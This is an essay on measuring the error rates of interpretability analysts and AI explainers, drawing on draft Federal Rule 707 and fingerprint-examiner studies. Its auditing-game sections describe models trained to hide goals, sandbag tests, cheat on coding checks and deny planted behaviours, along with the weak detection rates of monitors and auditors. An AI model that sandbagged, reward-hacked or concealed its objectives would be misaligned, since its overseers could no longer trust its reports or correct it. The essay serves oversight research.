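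In *Interpretability Team Priorities Update*, published on December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that tools for doing so were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. He added that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This limited role is sensible for a tool whose error rate is uncertain. An alarm from a monitor can prompt someone to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is a much weaker reason to assume that nothing is wrong.

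### Agents that explain circuits

Language models can also run experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that analyzes circuits by proposing what each component does, designing a test and revising its explanation. They compared its explanations with human experts' on six circuits from published research, and the agent appeared competitive with the experts.

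They then argued that this comparison proved less than it seemed to. The experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, so an agent could lose credit for finding something they had missed. And because the circuits came from published papers, the underlying language model might have memorized the answers or made an informed guess. Comparing only the final explanations would not reveal that an agent had recalled a paper and then run a few experiments, much as Carlson inspected the tire after he had signed his opinion.

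Haklay and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't need a human answer. If two components do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model's behavior. This can expose a wrong grouping in an explanation but, like other interventions on circuits, does little to show that the group has the right name.

Patel and colleagues' language model had a similar advantage, because the questions it received implied which groups to look for. A better test of either system would use an unpublished circuit in a model that doesn't solve the task in the obvious way.

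### Evidence from the wrong case

An AI-written report can reach the right conclusion while citing irrelevant evidence. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* by giving a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 60 passages from AI laws and policies and having it write structured reports on what they required. For some reports, Qwen also received internal evidence, such as labeled features that had been active when another model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage. It was told to cite evidence only when it directly supported a finding.

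In the control condition, Yoo replaced the internal evidence with evidence from a different passage and did not tell the report-writing model. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5, and higher scores are better in every column except the last.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage's wording | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
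| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The misuse score of 5.00 partly reflects the definition of misuse, which includes citing evidence from the wrong passage. The model cited 93.2% of the available feature entries when they came from the right passage and 95.9% when they came from the wrong one, so relevance seems to have made almost no difference to whether it cited them.

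In the control condition, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The model could still read the passage, so it could get the answer right, and it then attached irrelevant citations to its findings. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions were sensible would have approved many of these reports.

Adding internal evidence to notes on the wording raised the reports' average usefulness slightly, from 4.68 to 4.92. Yoo cautions that the improvement may not come from the combination itself, because those reports also had about 23 items of evidence to draw on, compared with three for the others.

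The experiment used only one small model as the report writer, and a stronger one might have noticed the mismatch. Yoo also did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. And the features of a second language model can't settle what a law requires, so even the right internal evidence could add little. But in a safety investigation, internal evidence might be the main reason to think that a model knew it was cheating. If that evidence were wrong, there would be no passage to keep the conclusion correct.

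Anyone who commissions such a report could run the same control. For example, they could take an AI-written account of the Claude Mythos Preview cheating episode, replace the features for avoiding suspicion with features from an innocent transcript, and request a new report. If the new report still concluded that the features revealed concealment, the features were not the reason for the conclusion.

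### Who the expert is

Suppose a company gives a regulator a file in which a language model has labeled 50,000 features, one of them "deception". The engineer who ran the software may know nothing about that feature, and the researcher who signs the file may have checked only 40 of the labels. The language model can't testify, and neither person judged for themselves that the feature represents deception.

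The researcher can honestly make a claim about the procedure, such as that its labels are right 90% of the time for features of this kind. But the procedure leaves the most important choices to the model, so the claim depends on the model's skill. Supporting it requires evidence of how well this model labels such features, which the researcher's degrees and years of experience don't provide.

Asking the model for its reasons won't help much. The rules committee requires explanations from experienced witnesses, and a language model can write these as fluently for a wrong label as for a right one. By Denbeaux and Risinger's astrology test, such explanations are no reason to trust the model.

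A researcher who testifies must defend the model's labels under Rule 702, but the rules are less clear if the company sends only the engineer to testify. Bellin writes in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

### The drafts of Rule 707

The federal rules committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. It voted eight to one to recommend publishing the first version, which came out for comment in August 2025. That draft covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. The evidence had to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony from a witness. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the example of a malpractice suit in which a party offers an AI system's report that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

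According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, the committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert, because it described how to get such evidence admitted.

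The committee considered three revised versions in May 2026. They differed mainly over when a human expert was necessary:

| Version | Expert needed to show the judge that the evidence is reliable? | Expert needed at trial? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always | No |
| Two | Ordinarily | No |
| Three | Always | Yes |

Members preferred the second version. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires a party to give its opponent reasonable notice. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in "exceptional circumstances" a judge may rely on other proof. The draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low error rate.

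One reason to require an expert is that a lawyer can cross-examine a person. The lawyer can make the expert admit that the explainer read only 15 passages, or that the scorer came from the same developer. Without an expert, the opponent may have to find these problems alone. But an expert's explanation may add little to validation tests, which is a reason to accept the tests without one. Someone who can describe how a model was trained but doesn't know how often its labels are wrong is in much the same position as Carlson. A good study of 1,000 similar features would be better evidence than that person's testimony.

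Validation tests still need interpretation. The draft note would have judges consider whether the system had been validated in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer had examined it, and whether others could reproduce or audit its output. A detection score of 92% on randomly chosen features would not show that the system had been validated for a label such as "deception". An expert could point this out, which is a good reason to expect expert testimony in most cases. But the phrase "exceptional circumstances" seems too restrictive if it would lead a judge to prefer a fluent expert whose method has no known error rate over a strong study presented without a witness.

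The draft note also likens AI systems with unexplainable results to human witnesses who rely on experience. It lets a low error rate help make up for the missing explanation, which is close to Denbeaux and Risinger's position on people.

The members also disagreed about whether courts needed the rule yet. The Justice Department's representative said the department would rather have no Rule 707, and that parties offering AI evidence without an expert was still a future problem. A federal public defender replied that her colleagues were already seeing it, for example with software that extracts the contents of a phone. She said a plain copy of the data may not need an expert, but courts should treat the evidence differently when an AI tool identifies patterns or infers relationships from that data.

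The committee sent the second version to its autumn meeting instead of publishing it again. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) represents companies and defense lawyers. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium, scheduled for October 2026, on whether Rule 707 and a companion draft on deepfakes were necessary and how to make them workable. Law360 has since reported that concerns about burdens on litigators and the definition of AI have slowed the project. Rule 707 was not in force in early December 2026 and could not be for years, because Furman told the committee in May that even a deepfake rule published that summer would not take effect before December 2028.

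### A million labels and no experience

A person who labels thousands of features may learn from the work, but a language model usually doesn't, because its weights stay the same unless its developer trains it further. An agent can correct itself while it works on one feature, as Liu and colleagues' agent did when it narrowed a description over five rounds of testing, but it may not carry over what it learned to the next one. The number of features a model has labeled is therefore not evidence of its skill.

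Training can give an explainer feedback that it doesn't get in ordinary use. A developer could reward it whenever its labels predict a feature's activity, which is measured independently of the explainer's opinion. With enough examples, the explainer could become very good at writing such labels, but it would learn only what the test rewarded. If the test's inactive passages were random, training would do little to teach it the difference between "plural nouns" and "words ending in s".

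Feedback from other labels is worse. Meng and colleagues' system learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so its training gave no sign when one of them was wrong. For claims about what a model intends, developers may have no right answers to train on, in which case neither a person nor a model can learn from mistakes.

Denbeaux and Risinger's other condition is that practitioners should face consequences for their errors. A wrong label has no consequences for the explainer, though it may harm a company that built an alarm on it. That risk gives the company a reason to test the explainer but doesn't make any particular label more accurate.

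A model has one large advantage over Carlson. Researchers can freeze a copy and test it on thousands of features in a day, and that same copy can write the company's labels. The measured error rate applies only to that version with that prompt, so the company needs to measure it again when it switches to a newer model.

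## Measuring an analyst's error rate with known answers

A known-answer test can supply the record that Carlson lacked. The tester withholds the right answers from the analyst and then scores the analyst's work against them, which measures how often the analyst is wrong even in work where mistakes normally stay hidden. Researchers have tested fingerprint examiners this way on a large scale. Much like interpretability analysts, these examiners compare patterns by eye and judge what they mean, and we can learn from both the good and the bad tests.

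### Four mistakes in 447 tests

In January 2002 a federal judge in Philadelphia ruled that FBI examiners could point out similarities between two fingerprints but could not tell a jury that they came from the same person. He had found no persuasive information about how often examiners were wrong. The government asked him to reconsider and offered the results of the FBI's annual proficiency tests. In his second opinion, *United States v. Llera Plaza*, Pollak (2002) wrote that FBI staff had taken 447 tests in seven years and made four mistakes. Three were missed matches, and the fourth was a false match that an FBI supervisor attributed to a clerical slip.

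Allan Bayle, who had worked at New Scotland Yard for 25 years, reviewed the tests for the defense. He found the prints far clearer than those from real crime scenes and thought too few were impossible to identify. He testified that if he gave his own experts these tests, they would "fall about laughing." Another defense witness, a laboratory auditor, pointed out that nobody could tell whether the test-takers had been free to consult each other.

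Pollak agreed that the tests were too easy, but he reversed himself and let the examiners testify, partly because the defense had produced no example of an FBI examiner making a false identification. He therefore saw no evidence that the error rate was unacceptably high. This reasoning treats undetected mistakes as correct identifications. In 2004 the FBI misidentified a print while investigating the Madrid train bombings, and the committee that later reviewed its methods recommended a proper test.

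Bayle conceded that one print the government planned to use at trial was clearer than most of those in the tests, so a good score on these easy tests might have been fair evidence of an examiner's accuracy on that print. But Denbeaux and Risinger object that neither of the judge's opinions describes the prints in the case, so a reader can't tell whether they were clear or borderline. The tests had little bearing on borderline prints.

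### What 169 fingerprint examiners got wrong

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) describe the test that the committee had recommended. They gave each of 169 practicing examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs, and knew which pairs came from the same finger. To make the pairs from different fingers difficult, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked similar. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out, call the comparison inconclusive or reject a print as too poor to compare.

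Examiners made 4,083 comparisons of usable prints from different fingers and wrongly declared a match in six, a false positive rate of about 0.15%. When the prints came from the same finger, they wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time. Eighty-five percent of examiners made at least one of these false negative errors, yet 65% of participants said they knew of no such mistake in their own work since training. Evidently, their casework had not given them the feedback to learn of these mistakes. More experienced examiners were not significantly more accurate.

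About seven months later, 72 of the examiners each judged 25 of their old pairs again, without knowing they had seen the pairs before. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". The examiners repeated none of the four false positives that the researchers could retest, but they repeated 30% of the false negatives.

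The newest test in the series took place in 2022, with 156 examiners and a larger FBI database. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports these answers:

| Answer | Prints from the same finger | Prints from different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% (false positives) |
| No match | 4.2% (false negatives) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
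| Print too poor to compare | 15.8% | 17.2% |

One participant made most of the false positives, so the average describes neither that person nor a typical examiner. Errors were similarly concentrated in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, where 80% of the 173 participants made no errors on bullets, 79% made none on cartridge cases, and a limited number of people made most of the errors.

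None of these fingerprint studies counts an inconclusive answer as an error, which greatly affects the error rate. In the 2022 test, false positives were 0.2% of all answers about prints from different fingers and about 0.3% of the definite ones. If every inconclusive answer about a usable print had counted as an error, the rate would have been about 16%. Counting them all would be unfair, since "inconclusive" may be the best answer about a smudge, but counting none lets an examiner avoid every error by never committing to an answer. One participant in the 2011 study made no false negatives but correctly ruled out only 5% of the pairs that came from different fingers. A useful report lists inconclusive answers separately so that readers can identify such examiners.

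### Consistency, agreement and bias

An error rate doesn't explain why an expert goes wrong. To separate several possible causes, the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror asks in *A Hierarchy of Expert Performance* (2016) whether an expert gives the same answer to the same evidence twice, whether different experts agree, and whether irrelevant information changes their answers. He asks these questions about both what experts observe and what they conclude.

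In one of Dror's examples, two DNA experts analyzed a mixed sample from a rape case. They knew that another man had accused the suspect as part of a plea bargain, and that the court would not admit the accusation without support from the DNA. Both concluded that the suspect could have contributed to the sample. Dror and a colleague later gave the same data to 17 experts who knew nothing about the accusation. One agreed with the original pair, 12 ruled the suspect out, and four found the data inconclusive. This suggests that the accusation influenced the original experts, although two people are a small group to compare with 17. The 17 experts also disagreed among themselves, even though they worked in one laboratory and followed the same procedures.

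More direct evidence comes from fingerprint examiners who unknowingly reviewed their own old cases. When researchers added a misleading detail, such as a confession by someone else, the examiners changed between 17% and 80% of their conclusions, depending on the circumstances. In the FBI's retest, which added no such details, examiners changed about 10%.

Observations can also shift, as when examiners who could see the suspect's print counted a different number of details in the print from the crime scene. In interpretability, noting that a feature is inactive on "bus" is an observation, and labeling the feature "plural nouns" is a conclusion. If two analysts disagree, it helps to know whether they saw different things or interpreted the same things differently.

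Consistency, agreement and resistance to bias still don't add up to accuracy, which a tester can measure only with known answers.

Masking can reduce bias by keeping suggestive information from the analyst. Dror recommends linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study and document the print from the crime scene before they see the suspect's. They may revise their notes afterward, within limits. The order matters because even relevant information can mislead, as *Biased and Biasing* points out. Similarly, an analyst could write a label before reading a language model's suggestion. This would have helped the DECODE expert who kept looking for ideas the software had suggested.

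Context may make an examiner's final answer more accurate, as some examiners argue, but it also makes their evidence less independent. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* replies that forensic examiners are in a poor position to judge the rest of a case, and that lowering their standard for a match when the suspect seems guilty puts innocent people at greater risk. Suppose investigators tell an interpretability analyst that a model cheated, and the analyst then labels an active feature "avoiding suspicion". Investigators who cite that label as further proof of cheating are counting their own belief twice.

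Some context is relevant. An analyst can't decide whether a feature belongs in the "Texas" group for a particular prompt without reading the prompt. A sensible rule is to withhold what the analyst doesn't need and reveal the rest in stages, with the analyst writing down an answer at each stage.

### Games with planted faults

Interpretability researchers have run similar tests, called auditing games. One team trains a model to have a fault, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected the objective.

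The result was encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to establish an error rate. The model also had a fault, so the game could not show how often the teams would report a fault in a model that had none.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team of three or four people trained five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three performed as well as they could but had harmless quirks. An opposing team of the same size had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations.

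The investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models further, they got two right, one fewer than if they had called every model sound.

The probes correctly flagged sandbagging in one model, but they also gave false alarms, and the team found their results hard to trust. Afterward, the researchers tried other techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and some seemed promising. But they knew the answers by then, and they caution that this success is not strong evidence that the team could have won.

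Taylor and colleagues also warn that they can't estimate error rates from one team and ten models, five of them from a practice round. Even three false alarms on three sound models are compatible with a long-run false-alarm rate as low as 37%, since a team with that rate would wrongly flag all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Still, anyone who relied on this team's accusations would have been misled about all three sound models.

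### When internal tools beat ordinary questions

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a test for AI investigators. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flattered every user, for example, and another subtly favored Russia's interests when it discussed policy. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the models not to admit it, which produced 56 models.

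The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another language model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
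| Conversation, plus many model-written openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many samples in which the target writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many samples in which the target must start its answer with given words | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus an attempt to make the target more honest by changing its activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups that had received the stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any group.

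The internal tools did help in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features suggested AI governance as a topic to ask about. But with each of two tools that used no internals, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the investigator discover this. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then knew what to test.

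An investigator may not know how to use a helpful feature. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable investigators may make better use of such features.

The comparison may also be unfair to sparse autoencoders. The tool showed features that were active on 50 general prompts, so it could easily have missed a feature that responds only to a rare situation. A skilled person choosing the prompts might do better. Still, a company that wants credit for looking inside its model should show that its analysts find more faults that way than by asking it questions.

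The success rates also don't measure how often an accusation would be right. Every model in the main test had a planted fault, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Someone with a list of the 14 planted behaviors could score 71% by naming ten at random. The investigator had no such list, but it could still raise its score by guessing common faults such as flattery.

### What a good score can prove

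An analyst who labels 30 features without a mistake has not shown that mistakes are rare. If the analyst's true error rate is p, the chance of making no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an analyst makes no errors in 30 cases, the upper limit p on their error rate is 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 cases without an error, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The 2011 fingerprint study could measure the group's false positive rate well, but not an individual's, because the average examiner compared only about 24 usable pairs from different fingers. Even a perfect record on that many pairs was compatible with a false positive rate of almost 12%.

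The time needed to judge 299 cases depends on the task. At the DECODE experts' pace, judging 299 features would take about seven hours. The sandbagging investigators spent 32 person-hours on each model in the first phase, so 299 sound models would have taken them about 9,600 hours, or roughly five years of work for one person. Human auditors of whole models are unlikely to establish a very low error rate this way, and they should not claim one.

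The number of faulty models also affects how much an alarm means. Suppose a test detects 90% of faulty models and wrongly accuses 5% of sound ones, and 2% of all models have the fault. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are faulty and the test catches 18. It also accuses 49 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are right, or 27%. In general:

share of alarms that are right = db / (db + f(1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of models that are faulty. If the company had tried the test on a set where half the models were faulty, 95% of the alarms would have been right, and it might have expected the same in practice. The test could still be useful, because investigating 67 models is easier than investigating 1,000. But an alarm from this test alone would not justify telling a regulator that a model is probably deceptive.

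These rates are easy to confuse. The 0.1% false positive rate from 2011 is the share of pairs from different fingers that examiners wrongly called a match. An article from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, misinterprets it as the share of declared matches that were wrong. That share was about 0.2%, and it depended on the mix of pairs. In the study, 59% of the relevant comparisons involved the same finger. If only 1% had, the same examiners would have been wrong in about one of every five matches they declared.

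A test should also separate skill from caution. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* explains that fingerprint examiners tend to say "different" and firearms examiners are readier to say "same", so a simple percentage of correct answers can mislead. One common measure of skill that allows for this is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The test with 90% detection and 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.9. So does a more cautious one with 73% detection and 1% false alarms. When 2% of models are faulty, about 60% of the cautious test's alarms are right, compared with 27% for the other, but it misses 27% of the faulty models instead of 10%. A company screening models for further study might prefer the first test, while one making a public accusation should prefer the second.

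### A test for interpretability analysts

The forensic studies and auditing games suggest a procedure that would work for people and language models:

1. The analyst states the claim precisely, including the kinds of features or models it covers.
2. Someone else prepares the cases and keeps the mix secret. Some cases contain nothing to find.
3. The analyst sees the least suggestive evidence first and records an answer at each stage. "I can't tell" is an acceptable answer.
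4. Some cases come back weeks later in a different order, some go to a second analyst, and some carry a misleading hint.
5. The tester reports detections, false alarms and undecided cases for each analyst, with the uncertainty in each rate.

The right answers come from different places for the three practices:

| Practice | Source of the right answer | Cases with nothing to find | What to mask |
|---|---|---|---|
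| Labeling features | Activity that the tester measured on new texts | Features with no coherent pattern | Existing labels and scores |
| Interpreting circuits | Networks the tester built, and interventions the analyst has not seen | Influential features that play no common role | The expected algorithm |
| Explanations by language models | The same sources, for thousands of cases | Evidence from the wrong model or prompt | Published answers and clues in the prompt |

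For an ordinary label, the tester could measure a feature's activation on "children", "bus" and hundreds of other words, then ask someone who has only the analyst's label to predict the results. The test should include near misses, including texts that activate similar features, as McCann proposed. This checks whether the label describes when the feature is active, but not whether a name such as "deception" is the right one.

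Testing claims about deception requires harder cases. The tester could train a model to lie about certain facts after checking that it knows them. The analyst would then have to distinguish features that track these lies from features that respond to honest mistakes or to stories about liars. If no feature tracks the lies, the correct answer is that none does.

For circuits, the tester could set a small network's weights by hand, as Olah and colleagues did for their artificial curve detector. Several descriptions might still fit, as they did in the XOR networks. Marking an analyst wrong for describing the same computation differently would be unfair, so the tester should score predictions. The tester could run 40 interventions in advance, including some for which the descriptions imply different results, and ask the analyst to predict what happened.

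When the analyst is a language model, the test should use the same version and prompt that will write the real explanations. The tester could repeat some cases with swapped evidence, as Yoo did, and count how often the model draws the same conclusion. Any circuits in the test should be unpublished. If another language model grades the answers, people should check a sample of the grades.

People may take more care when they know they are being tested. Ideally, Ulery and colleagues would have hidden test prints among ordinary cases, but this would be difficult for laboratories that handle physical evidence. Interpretability work is already electronic, so a company could add cases with known answers to an analyst's normal queue much more easily. It could also tell the analyst the answers afterward, giving feedback that this work usually lacks, but it would then need new cases for the next test.

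A second analyst is most useful when the two analysts tend to make different mistakes. No two examiners in the 2011 study made the same false positive, so an independent check would probably have caught every one. Two copies of one language model may make the same errors, so a company should measure how often they do before counting the second copy as a check.

### Planted faults and natural ones

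Planted faults may differ from those that arise by accident in ordinary training, so an analyst could become very good at finding planted faults and still miss accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models received narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually would. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results on model organisms, the field's term for models with planted faults, depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them.

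Averaged across tools, the AuditBench investigator succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviors. A company that tested its analysts only on the easiest group would badly overestimate their success rate on the hardest.

An analyst might also do better on natural faults than on planted ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained to fool investigators may be harder to catch than one that learned to sandbag by accident. A model that reasons openly about its plan might also be easier to catch than one whose trainers built the behavior in directly.

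One response is to plant the same fault using many methods and report the results for each separately. If an analyst does well with every method, the score is less likely to depend on one of them. *How to train your model organism* proposes measuring whether a planted model's activations look natural before using it in a test. Both checks would help, but neither can rule out a difference that nobody has thought to look for.

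The best evidence would come from natural faults that someone has confirmed by other means. Suppose users discover that a released model gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English, and the developer traces the problem to its training data. The developer could give analysts who haven't heard about the problem both that model and similar models without it. Fingerprint examiners get comparable evidence when they identify an unknown person from a full set of prints and other records later confirm the name. Denbeaux and Risinger regard this as real feedback, which examiners usually don't get after comparing a partial print.

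Planted faults remain necessary because confirmed natural faults will probably be scarce. If only ten were available and an analyst found them all, the analyst's true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The sample would also favor faults that people can discover without looking inside the model, while the main reason to look inside is to find the hidden ones.

Analysts who can't find planted faults should have to explain why they would do better with natural ones. Those who succeed can report their results, for example that they found 52 of 60 planted faults of four kinds and wrongly reported faults in 4 of 100 sound models. A regulator could use those results to decide how much weight to give the analysts' next finding, provided the new case resembles the test cases.
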